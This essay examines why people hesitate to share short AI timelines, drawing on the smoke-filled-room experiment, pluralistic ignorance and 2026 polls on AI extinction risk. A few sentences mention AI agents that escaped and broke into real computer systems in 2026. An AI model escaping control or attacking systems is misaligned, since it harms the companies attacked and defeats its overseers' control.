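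Rosenfeld's hesitation illustrates the public side of the "tinfoil hat" problem, in which people who find a forecast credible keep quiet because they expect to look foolish. According to *Don't be silly*, a blog post about AI and embarrassment, computer science departments ostracized people who talked openly about human-level AI, and to avoid ridicule, researchers said they worked on "machine learning". The post offers no evidence for this, and "machine learning" was often the more exact name. But the silence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines, and thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

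### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire, then piped what looked like smoke into the room through a vent. They waited up to six minutes for someone to report it. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Other students sat with two actors who had been told to seem unconcerned, and who shrugged and went back to their forms when the student noticed the smoke. Only 10% of these students reported it.

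In a third version, three real subjects sat together. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38%, even though it made people cough. When alone, 75% of subjects had reported it, so if three people acted independently, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment* gives 38% as the share of individuals who reported the smoke, which makes the effect look smaller than it was.

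EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes three of the reasons Latané and Darley identified for why bystanders fail to act. Audience inhibition is the fear of embarrassing oneself in front of others. Social influence is the tendency to take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling that somebody else will deal with it.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If embarrassment keeps people quiet, they will still admit their worry to an anonymous pollster, and may speak up once they learn that others share it. If seeing others stay calm has changed what people believe, they will have less worry to hide. And people who feel no responsibility might talk freely about the danger but leave experts to deal with it.

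The experiment does not show that crowds always make people passive. A study of video footage from several countries, quoted on the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are around. But a fight is much easier to recognize than a fire when the smoke may be only steam, and AI forecasts are at least as ambiguous as the smoke.

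### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks the students were uneasy but afraid of looking panicky, so each tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI, and that people waiting for one should start work on the danger at once.

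Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, doubts that even fire alarms work this way. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which a subject surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suggests that an alarm may help mainly by giving cautious people something objective to point to. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested instead that people leave when an alarm rings because they have practiced doing so since childhood.

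Grace expects concern about a danger to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. The escaped agents, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' call for a slowdown all made the danger easier to discuss, but none of them settled the argument, and the president called the danger a hoax within a week of the resignation. Grace admits that the gradual process may not be good enough. Buildings have fire alarms because somebody paid to install them, so the lack of one for AI might be a reason to build one, for example by agreeing in advance which test results should trigger which precautions.

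Like the people in the smoke-filled room, people who hear a frightening AI forecast look to others for help interpreting it and can't easily tell real calm from pretended calm. A colleague's silence is therefore weak evidence that they have considered the forecast and rejected it.

But the students could see the smoke, whereas a forecast is about something that hasn't happened, and most listeners can't check the evidence for it. Reporting smoke also takes only a minute or two, while acting on a short timeline might mean changing careers. Latané and Darley knew how students behaved when they were alone. Nobody knows how people would respond to a short timeline if they had never seen anyone else's reaction, so it is impossible to say how much of the present inaction comes from following others. The smoke was also harmless, so the students who stayed in their seats were in no danger, though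 they had no good reason to believe that.

In his essay, Yudkowsky uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to answer people who would put off work on a distant danger. If astronomers picked up radio signals from an alien spaceship, saw it through their telescopes and knew that it would land in thirty years, people would start preparing immediately. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the forecast but thinks it is too early to act. It doesn't answer someone who doubts the forecast, because Russell's example assumes that astronomers already know the aliens are coming.

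AI agents broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, which is evidence that companies can already lose control of their systems for a time. Predicting a permanent loss of human control takes further argument.

### What people think others believe

Yudkowsky describes the students' behavior as pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks few others do. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related theory, the spiral of silence, in the 1970s. In this theory, people keep quiet when they sense their view is unpopular, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the view seem rarer, which discourages others from speaking. This process can produce pluralistic ignorance, but it can also begin with people who correctly believe they are in a minority.

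When people who hold a view are less willing to speak than those who reject it, the view can seem much less common than it is. Suppose that 40 of an office's 100 workers take short timelines seriously and 60 do not. If a tenth of the believers and half of the skeptics mention the subject, their colleagues will hear from 4 believers and 30 skeptics, and a view with 40% support will seem to have about 12%.

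The best measurement of such a gap concerns climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate how many Americans were worried about climate change or supported various climate policies. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same way.

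| View | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Supports the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each question, between 79% and 88% of respondents underestimated support. Some may have been guessing, since people with no idea tend to say 50%, which is too low for any popular policy. But guessing can't explain averages well below 50%. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, and people who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news underestimated support by more, even after allowing for their own politics.

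The gap may keep people from acting. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that supporters fall into the trap of assuming that most people disagree with them and concluding that little can be done in a democracy. The survey measured what people believed about one another but did not test whether those beliefs had kept anyone quiet.

Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for AI. It would require asking people whether they take the danger seriously and what share of the country they think does. Polls cover only the first question, and in them most Americans express at least some concern that AI could threaten human survival.

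People may underestimate this concern too. Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions of public opinion can lag behind actual opinion by decades, especially when opinion has changed recently and policy has not. People also judge national opinion partly by those around them, who may not be typical. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. A student who took classmates as typical would have underestimated national support by about 30 percentage points.

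However, concern about AI is much more common than belief in a short timeline. Rosenfeld warns his family that only a minority thinks AI could automate nearly everything and transform civilization within a few years, and he is probably right. Believers may be right to expect most guests at a dinner party to disagree with them about 2030. They are more likely to underestimate how many guests are already uneasy about AI and would be willing to listen.

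### Sincerity and trust

How foolish a person feels when repeating a forecast also depends on whether listeners believe the people who made it. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO on September 13–15, 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

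Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

The two results are compatible because people can believe someone is sincere without trusting them. A person might think Sam Altman really is afraid of AI and trust him less for continuing to build it. Anyone who ignores an executive's warnings out of distrust should be just as wary of that executive's promises that the next model will be safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

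A warning can be sincere and still help a company, so it helps to ask what the speaker gives up by making it. The executives who called for a slower pace in September risked less than it might seem. If all the leading companies slow down together, none has to lose its position, and new rules may make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Slowing down alone would put a company's position at much greater risk, so it would be stronger evidence that its executives meant what they said.

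People who resign can give up much more. Kokotajlo's $2 million is one example. Geoffrey Hinton left a highly paid job at Google and now spends much of his time warning about AI. Former insiders may have some self-interest, since they can gain an audience and the respect of people who share their fears. But it would be odd to give up that much money just to make a former employer's products sound impressive.

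Even so, a sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Followers of failed prophecies have given up their homes and savings. An insider's testimony deserves extra weight mainly on things only insiders can see. Coxon was in a good position to know whether researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw hazards and carried on because they feared a competitor. Working there gave Coxon much less advantage in judging whether AI might threaten human life by the end of the decade.

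People who resign in public are also likely to be among the most alarmed. If 1% of a company's 5,000 employees expected a catastrophe, that would be 50 people, enough for one to resign every month for four years. The views of those who stay are therefore more informative about opinion inside the company.

Suppose many current employees of an AI company told a reporter that its strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. "Many" is imprecise, and a story about a model too dangerous to release can make its maker look impressive, as Carlini might have said of GPT-2 in 2019. But a company earns less from a model it can't sell, and employees who speak without publicly resigning don't become famous for it. Their fears would also be about models that already existed, so their testimony would be more direct evidence of danger than a forecast is.

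### Telling friends and family

In *A friction in my dealings with friends*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recounts disliking the title of a panel discussion he had been invited to join, "AI: opportunities and fears". The word "fears" can make a claim about the world sound like a description of the speaker's feelings. A friend who hears "I'm scared of AI" may offer comfort, whereas "I think there's a one-in-ten chance of disaster" invites the friend to ask why.

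Some people advocate stating the whole view plainly. They argue that hints and euphemisms sound evasive, and that friends may feel misled if they later learn what the speaker really thinks. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tested something like this at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

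In surveys before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
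| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one complete newcomer | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the increase was this large partly because people had to choose among broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also co-authored the study.

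A bigger problem with applying this result to conversations with relatives is that the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title. The result suggests that a blunt case can persuade some newcomers who are willing to listen. We can't infer from it how relatives will react, or whether people think less of someone who makes such a case, since the survey had no question about what respondents thought of Soares.

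Another approach is to start with nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who come from campaigning and policy organizations, wanted to find ways to build public demand for regulation. They ran the test before the alarm of September 2026, and a friend may respond differently in conversation than strangers did to campaign messages.

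Messages can also win support for regulation without changing anyone's forecast. A message that makes a mother worry about her son's chatbot gives her no reason to expect transformative AI by 2030. That hardly matters to a campaigner who wants a law passed, but such a message would have done little for Rosenfeld, who wanted the people close to him to know what he thought.

A speaker can also keep the forecast and leave out the stranger ideas associated with it. In a comment under Häggström's post, someone worried about AI agreed that talk of immortal souls and consciousness after the "singularity" puts ordinary people off. For this commenter, short timelines had made such talk less necessary, because the main worry was now whether loved ones and everyone else alive would survive into the 2030s and 2040s.

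Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, suggest rationing strange claims. They imagine that everyone has a limited supply of "weirdness points", which they use up whenever they say or do something that others find odd. By this reasoning, a vegan who plans to be frozen after death and also thinks AI may kill everyone might do better not to mention the freezing. The advice is plausible, but it doesn't seem to have been tested on AI forecasts. If a forecast sounds strange partly because few people mention it, everyone who follows this advice helps to keep it strange, while Grace's brave early speakers make it easier for the next person to speak. *Don't be silly* recommends that people accept looking silly and talk about it anyway.

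Rosenfeld speaks plainly in his letter but makes several concessions. He tells his family that his views are not mainstream, that he was skeptical for a long time, and that he may one day cringe at how wrong he was. He describes the possible benefits of AI as well as the possible deaths, and guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst catastrophes. He also suggests things a worried reader could do.

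Rosenfeld doesn't report how his family took the letter, so it illustrates the advice but doesn't show whether it works. Still, his readers already knew whether he tended to exaggerate, an advantage no public speaker has. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research, dating back to the 1940s, which found that personal contact with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. If the same is true of AI, a level-headed friend may be more convincing than a chief executive whom most people distrust.

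### Respectable or partisan?

After the alarm of September 2026, people who believed in short timelines could mention that the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down. That took less courage than repeating a prediction from a blog. But after Trump called the danger a hoax, the same remark could also sound like an attack on the president.

Earlier surveys showed little sign of a party divide. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society in October 2025. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

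In Public First's September poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, so the fear was not confined to one party. The gap is wider than the one in 2025, but the questions were too different for the comparison to show a growing divide. Trump's posts also appeared on the second of the poll's three days, too late for the poll to measure their full effect.

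It is harder to tell whether people became more willing to say so aloud. A pollster would have to ask people how comfortable they would feel raising the subject with coworkers and how many of those coworkers they think agree, and nobody seems to have asked this before and after September. The climate survey suggests endorsements from prominent people may not be enough. By 2022, scientists and many governments had been warning about climate change for decades and most Americans were worried about it, yet the average American still thought the worried were a minority.

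## Public worry, and why a nearer date barely raises it

On September 30, 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. Someone who keeps quiet about AI at work for fear of being the only one worried probably has colleagues who are worried too.

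Two political scientists tested whether people worry more when told that AI might transform the world sooner. They used forecasts of job losses and found that the date made little difference.

### What pollsters asked in September 2026

Other pollsters got different figures that month, largely because they asked different questions. In Public First's poll for POLITICO, 17% of adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact total, which The Express Tribune rounds up to "about two-thirds".

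*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a CNN poll described in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), three-quarters felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI eventually surpassing human intelligence.

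The lowest figure comes from the spring, when YouGov (2026) asked people to pick any number of words from a list to describe their feelings about advances in AI. Of those who answered, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | U.S. adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
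| Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | U.S. adults | Worry that AI will harm people on its own | Most worried |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2 | 1,099 adult citizens | Feelings about advances in AI | 47% concerned |

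People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a bit more than 10% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are "very concerned" and tell Public First that they see a "moderate" risk. The headline figures also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% without the "somewhat concerned", and Public First's 63% falls to 37% without the "moderate" group. The 17% who think destruction is almost certain are far more pessimistic than Hubinger or Sempere, though some may have meant to express strong alarm rather than a probability close to 100%.

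CNN's three-quarters and YouGov's 47% could describe much the same public, because the two polls also used different question formats. CNN's respondents had to choose between two sets of feelings, so someone slightly more fearful than hopeful counted the same as someone who was terrified. YouGov's respondents could stop after choosing a word or two, and someone who had already chosen "cautious" may have felt that "concerned" added little.

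The alarm in September doesn't seem to have changed people's general view of AI. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, 53% said so.

Random sampling error explains little of the variation. Public First gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which is what the textbook formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,064 people (98 ÷ √2,064). CBS News (2026) also surveyed 2,064 people, with YouGov in May, but reported a margin of 2.7 points. The larger margin presumably allows for weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points implies that its 2,140 interviews were about as informative as 1,140 from a simple random sample. A smaller margin can reflect a less cautious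 calculation rather than a better poll, and no margin of error covers the effects of question wording.

Wording also affects how many people seem to want AI development to stop. In Public First's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer a slowdown if the poll offered it.

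Worried people also differ in which danger they have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents doing harm on their own. Only the second is the loss of control that Hubinger and Amodei described. Someone who fears criminals with chatbots may be very concerned about AI without any view on when, or whether, machines will surpass humans.

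### Liberals and conservatives

Worry about AI grew between 2023 and 2026, but not among everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people's answers at the beginning and end of that period:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

In three years, a 3-point gap with conservatives ahead became a 17-point gap with liberals ahead. This is better evidence of a growing divide than a comparison of different pollsters' questions. Other polls from September 2026 show similar gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was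 developing too fast.

The divide may be fairly new. As recently as March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Democrats and Republicans still agree about much of what the government should do. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of each wanted it to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about the environment and about competition with other countries.

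Republicans may have followed Trump, who favors rapid development, and Democrats may have reacted against him. But YouGov's two readings can't show when the gap opened, so it may have existed before he called the danger a hoax.

The trend also suggests that a nearer date is not enough to raise worry. Forecasters shortened their timelines considerably over these years, and news of AI's progress reached conservatives as well as liberals. If shorter timelines were enough to alarm people, conservatives should have become more worried too. This evidence is not conclusive, because much else changed between 2023 and 2026 and the two groups follow different news.

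Polls that don't separate the two groups give mixed results for the period. Late in 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had been improving for two years before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Both findings can be right, since a person who finds AI more useful each year may also become more worried about it.

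### The experiment on dates

An experiment can separate the effect of a date from everything else that changes over three years. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to let "transformative AI" replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The term usually has a broader meaning, but here it covers only the effect on jobs. One of these groups read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group received no timeline.

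Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The passages were otherwise alike, so comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group shows the effect of the date. Comparing all three forecast groups with the control group shows the effect of reading any forecast.

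The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) reports that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When they pooled the three groups, Menon and Zhang found that reading a forecast made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy views.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), differs slightly from the abstract, which is the better guide where they disagree. The press release says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that people who read an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. It adds that only the 2060 forecast, taken by itself, significantly raised worry about job loss.

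### How small an effect it could detect

A null result means only that any effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. With four equal groups, each would have about 610 people. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. For two groups of 610, the smallest effect that meets both standards is

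(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.16 standard deviations is about 8 percentage points. An experiment of this size would probably detect the effect if a nearer date raised the share of worried people from 50% to 58%, but would miss a rise to 54% about seven times in ten.

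Pooling the three forecast groups compares about 1,830 people with 610, which lowers the smallest detectable effect to 0.13 standard deviations. This may partly explain why Menon and Zhang found an effect of reading a forecast but generally not of the date. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points, they would have needed roughly 6,300 people in each group. The results are therefore evidence against an early date causing widespread alarm, but they don't rule out smaller effects that might still matter to a campaigner.

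To show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast, researchers have to compare those two groups directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.08, which was not. The difference between them could still easily be due to chance. The 2060 result could also be a false positive, since experiments with many outcomes tend to produce a few. With eight outcomes and three dates, there would be 24 comparisons with the control group, and on average about one would look significant even if the forecasts had no effect.

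### Why the date made little difference

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near events concretely. The theory's "psychological distance" includes distance in time and space, how socially remote the affected people are, and how hypothetical the event seems. On this view, a forecast for 2026 should be more vivid than one for 2060 and therefore more worrying.

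Time may matter less than the theory suggests. Zhang had found something similar several years earlier. In eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, the U.S. National Science Foundation asked people whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, without specifying a time frame. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes how Zhang and Allan Dafoe updated the question in 2018 and randomly assigned people to versions that specified the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or no time frame. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

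Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people read various accounts of AI and were more concerned about job loss, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity. This doesn't show that people would worry more about extinction if it were closer, because the present and future harms differed in kind as well as in date. People may worry more about disinformation, for example, because they have seen it.

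Another possible explanation, which the press release tentatively offers for the 2060 result, is that people didn't believe the early dates. This is logical, because AI that has arrived by 2026 has also arrived by 2060, so arrival by the later date must be at least as probable. A nearer date can therefore make the danger seem closer but less likely, and the two effects may cancel out. For example, a reader might give a 60% chance that AI will replace most workers by 2060 and a 15% chance that it will do so by 2026. If worry is proportional to probability, the nearer event would have to seem four times as bad to cause the same worry.

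In this way the "tinfoil hat" problem could get worse as timelines get shorter, since the forecast that should be most urgent also sounds most like a crank's. People who doubted the 2026 forecast in March 2024 had some reason to. By the end of 2025, economists still found no significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found each forecast, so this explanation is a guess.

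A third explanation is that people already expected AI soon, so the early dates were not news to them. This fits the finding that the forecasts did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur. But if so, the 2060 forecast should have reassured them, and it was the only one that significantly increased worry about job loss. The estimates of the control group, which read no forecast, could help distinguish this explanation from disbelief. If the control group typically expected automation around 2026, the early date was not new information. If it typically expected automation decades later, readers of the early forecasts must have ignored or rejected them.

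People may also expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. People who feel safe have little reason to care whether the change comes in 2026 or 2060. This could explain why an earlier date didn't make people more worried about their own jobs, but it is a weaker explanation for why their concern about general unemployment didn't rise either.

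The participants' ages are another reason to doubt that they were thinking mainly of themselves. Anyone who was over 30 in 2024 will be at least 67 in 2060, so most of the adults in the experiment could expect to have retired by then. If they had cared only about their own careers, 2060 should have worried them least. Retirement doesn't seem to stop people worrying about AI in general, either. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 39% of baby boomers, then aged 61 to 80, were very concerned about AI and another 43% were somewhat concerned.

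The feeling of being exempt may weaken as people use AI more. At the end of 2025, the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Fear was greatest among heavy users and those who used AI for the main part of their work, such as programming. But *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that giving British adults some direct experience of generative AI did not make them feel more at risk. A short trial may not be enough to change anyone's mind. Programmers may also be more afraid simply because AI is better at their work.

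These explanations are compatible, and people in the same group may have had different reasons for not reacting. People can change their minds about automation, even if a date alone seldom makes them do so. In a randomized experiment, Arntz and colleagues found that scientific evidence about automation's likely effects on employment made people less concerned. Menon's description of people's beliefs about automation as "stubborn" may therefore be too general.

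### Concern without new policy views

The pooled result also doesn't explain why people who became more concerned about unemployment did not want the government to do more. Zhang had seen this before, in three experiments described in Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalization.

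One reason may be that people who fear the same danger can prefer different remedies. If a conservative and a socialist both start to fear mass unemployment, the conservative may want tax cuts and the socialist a basic income, so average support for each policy could stay the same. Many people may also have supported retraining already, which would leave little room for an increase.

The evidence is mixed on whether fear changes people's policy views. In an experiment with about 4,300 American workers, the perceived threat of automation had considerable effects on political preferences. But Haslberger and colleagues found that British adults who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy even though they felt no more at risk. Perhaps using AI made them think about how it would affect other people. A campaigner can't assume that frightening people is either necessary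 or sufficient to win their support for a policy.

### When the public expects AI

Whether an early date surprises people depends on what they expected before, and surveys of the public disagree about that by decades.

| Survey | Milestone | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% chance within 10 years |
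| United States, 2023 | AGI | In 2 years |
| United States, 2023 | Human-level AI, and superintelligence | In 5 years |
| Sweden, 2025 | AGI | More than 20 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's public panel, 2026 | AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2037 |

The 2018 figure comes from GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, another part of Zhang and Dafoe's survey. The 2023 figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which Pauketat, Manoli and their coauthors (2024) analyzed. Taken literally, those answers mean that the median American adult had a shorter timeline than almost any expert, and that someone who read the 2026 forecast the following March would have learned nothing new.

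Respondents probably did not mean these answers literally. Most researchers use "AGI" for something close to human-level AI, yet respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI. They also expected superintelligence to arrive at the same time as human-level AI. People who had recently tried ChatGPT may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean a chatbot that can talk about anything.

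People can also give inconsistent answers to detailed questions. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panels to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. At the time, AI could manage tasks of an hour and a half. The public's median answer was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. The public therefore expected the length to double in about eight months, but its median date for eight-hour tasks was 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the two medians imply that progress will almost stop after 2026.

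The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, so it's possible that no one held this odd combination of views. Still, many people seem to extend the recent trend when they forecast the next few months, but rely on a general sense that big changes take a long time when they forecast a date. In the 2023 U.S. survey, the general sense may instead have been that AI was already nearly there.

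In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said more slowly. That makes it harder to believe that most people had seriously expected superintelligence by 2028. People without a settled timeline can give a pollster a date and soon forget it, and they may forget an expert's date just as quickly.

### From jobs to extinction

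Menon and Zhang's experiment concerned jobs, and a forecast of human extinction could have a different effect. A teacher may expect AI to replace programmers but not teachers, whereas extinction would kill teachers too. The date also matters more directly to older people, since a 70-year-old has little personal reason to fear extinction in 2060 but as much reason as anyone to fear it in 2030. But extinction is harder to believe in than unemployment, and an early date may make it even less believable.

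The experiment also took place in March 2024, more than two years before the alarm of September 2026. Participants had not seen AI agents attack a company or heard the heads of the leading laboratories ask for a slowdown, so a date two years away may have sounded more outlandish then than it does now. Researchers could test whether the result still holds by repeating the experiment with forecasts of extinction and asking people how much they believe each one. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to the most frightening forecasts.

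### Worry, priorities and action

People can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about any number of dangers without having to choose among them. To find out what matters most to people, pollsters often ask them to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. Someone who calls AI a grave danger when a pollster brings it up may still answer "prices" or "health care" to that question.

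In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be important aims of the government's approach to AI. They were rating aims only within AI policy and could call all of them important, so the result doesn't show whether they would give up anything else to achieve them.

Voters worried about AI also had no obvious party to support, so even those who were very worried could still vote on other issues. 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better and 21% said the Republicans would, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

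Worry has not kept people from using AI. While the share of very worried voters was rising in the Fox News polls, the share using AI at least once a month also rose, reaching 48% by late 2025, six points more than in June. Someone can fear AI and still use it without hypocrisy, since one person's boycott would do almost nothing to slow the industry. AI companies can therefore gain customers while the public becomes more afraid of what they are building.

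Protest takes more effort, so it is a better sign of commitment. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, and if Quinnipiac is right, about 100 million of them are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If one in a thousand of those people attended a demonstration, there would be 100,000 protesters, enough to give the cause a large public presence. By contrast, a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what its caption calls "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph doesn't measure national turnout, and people can also act by writing to politicians, giving money or changing jobs.

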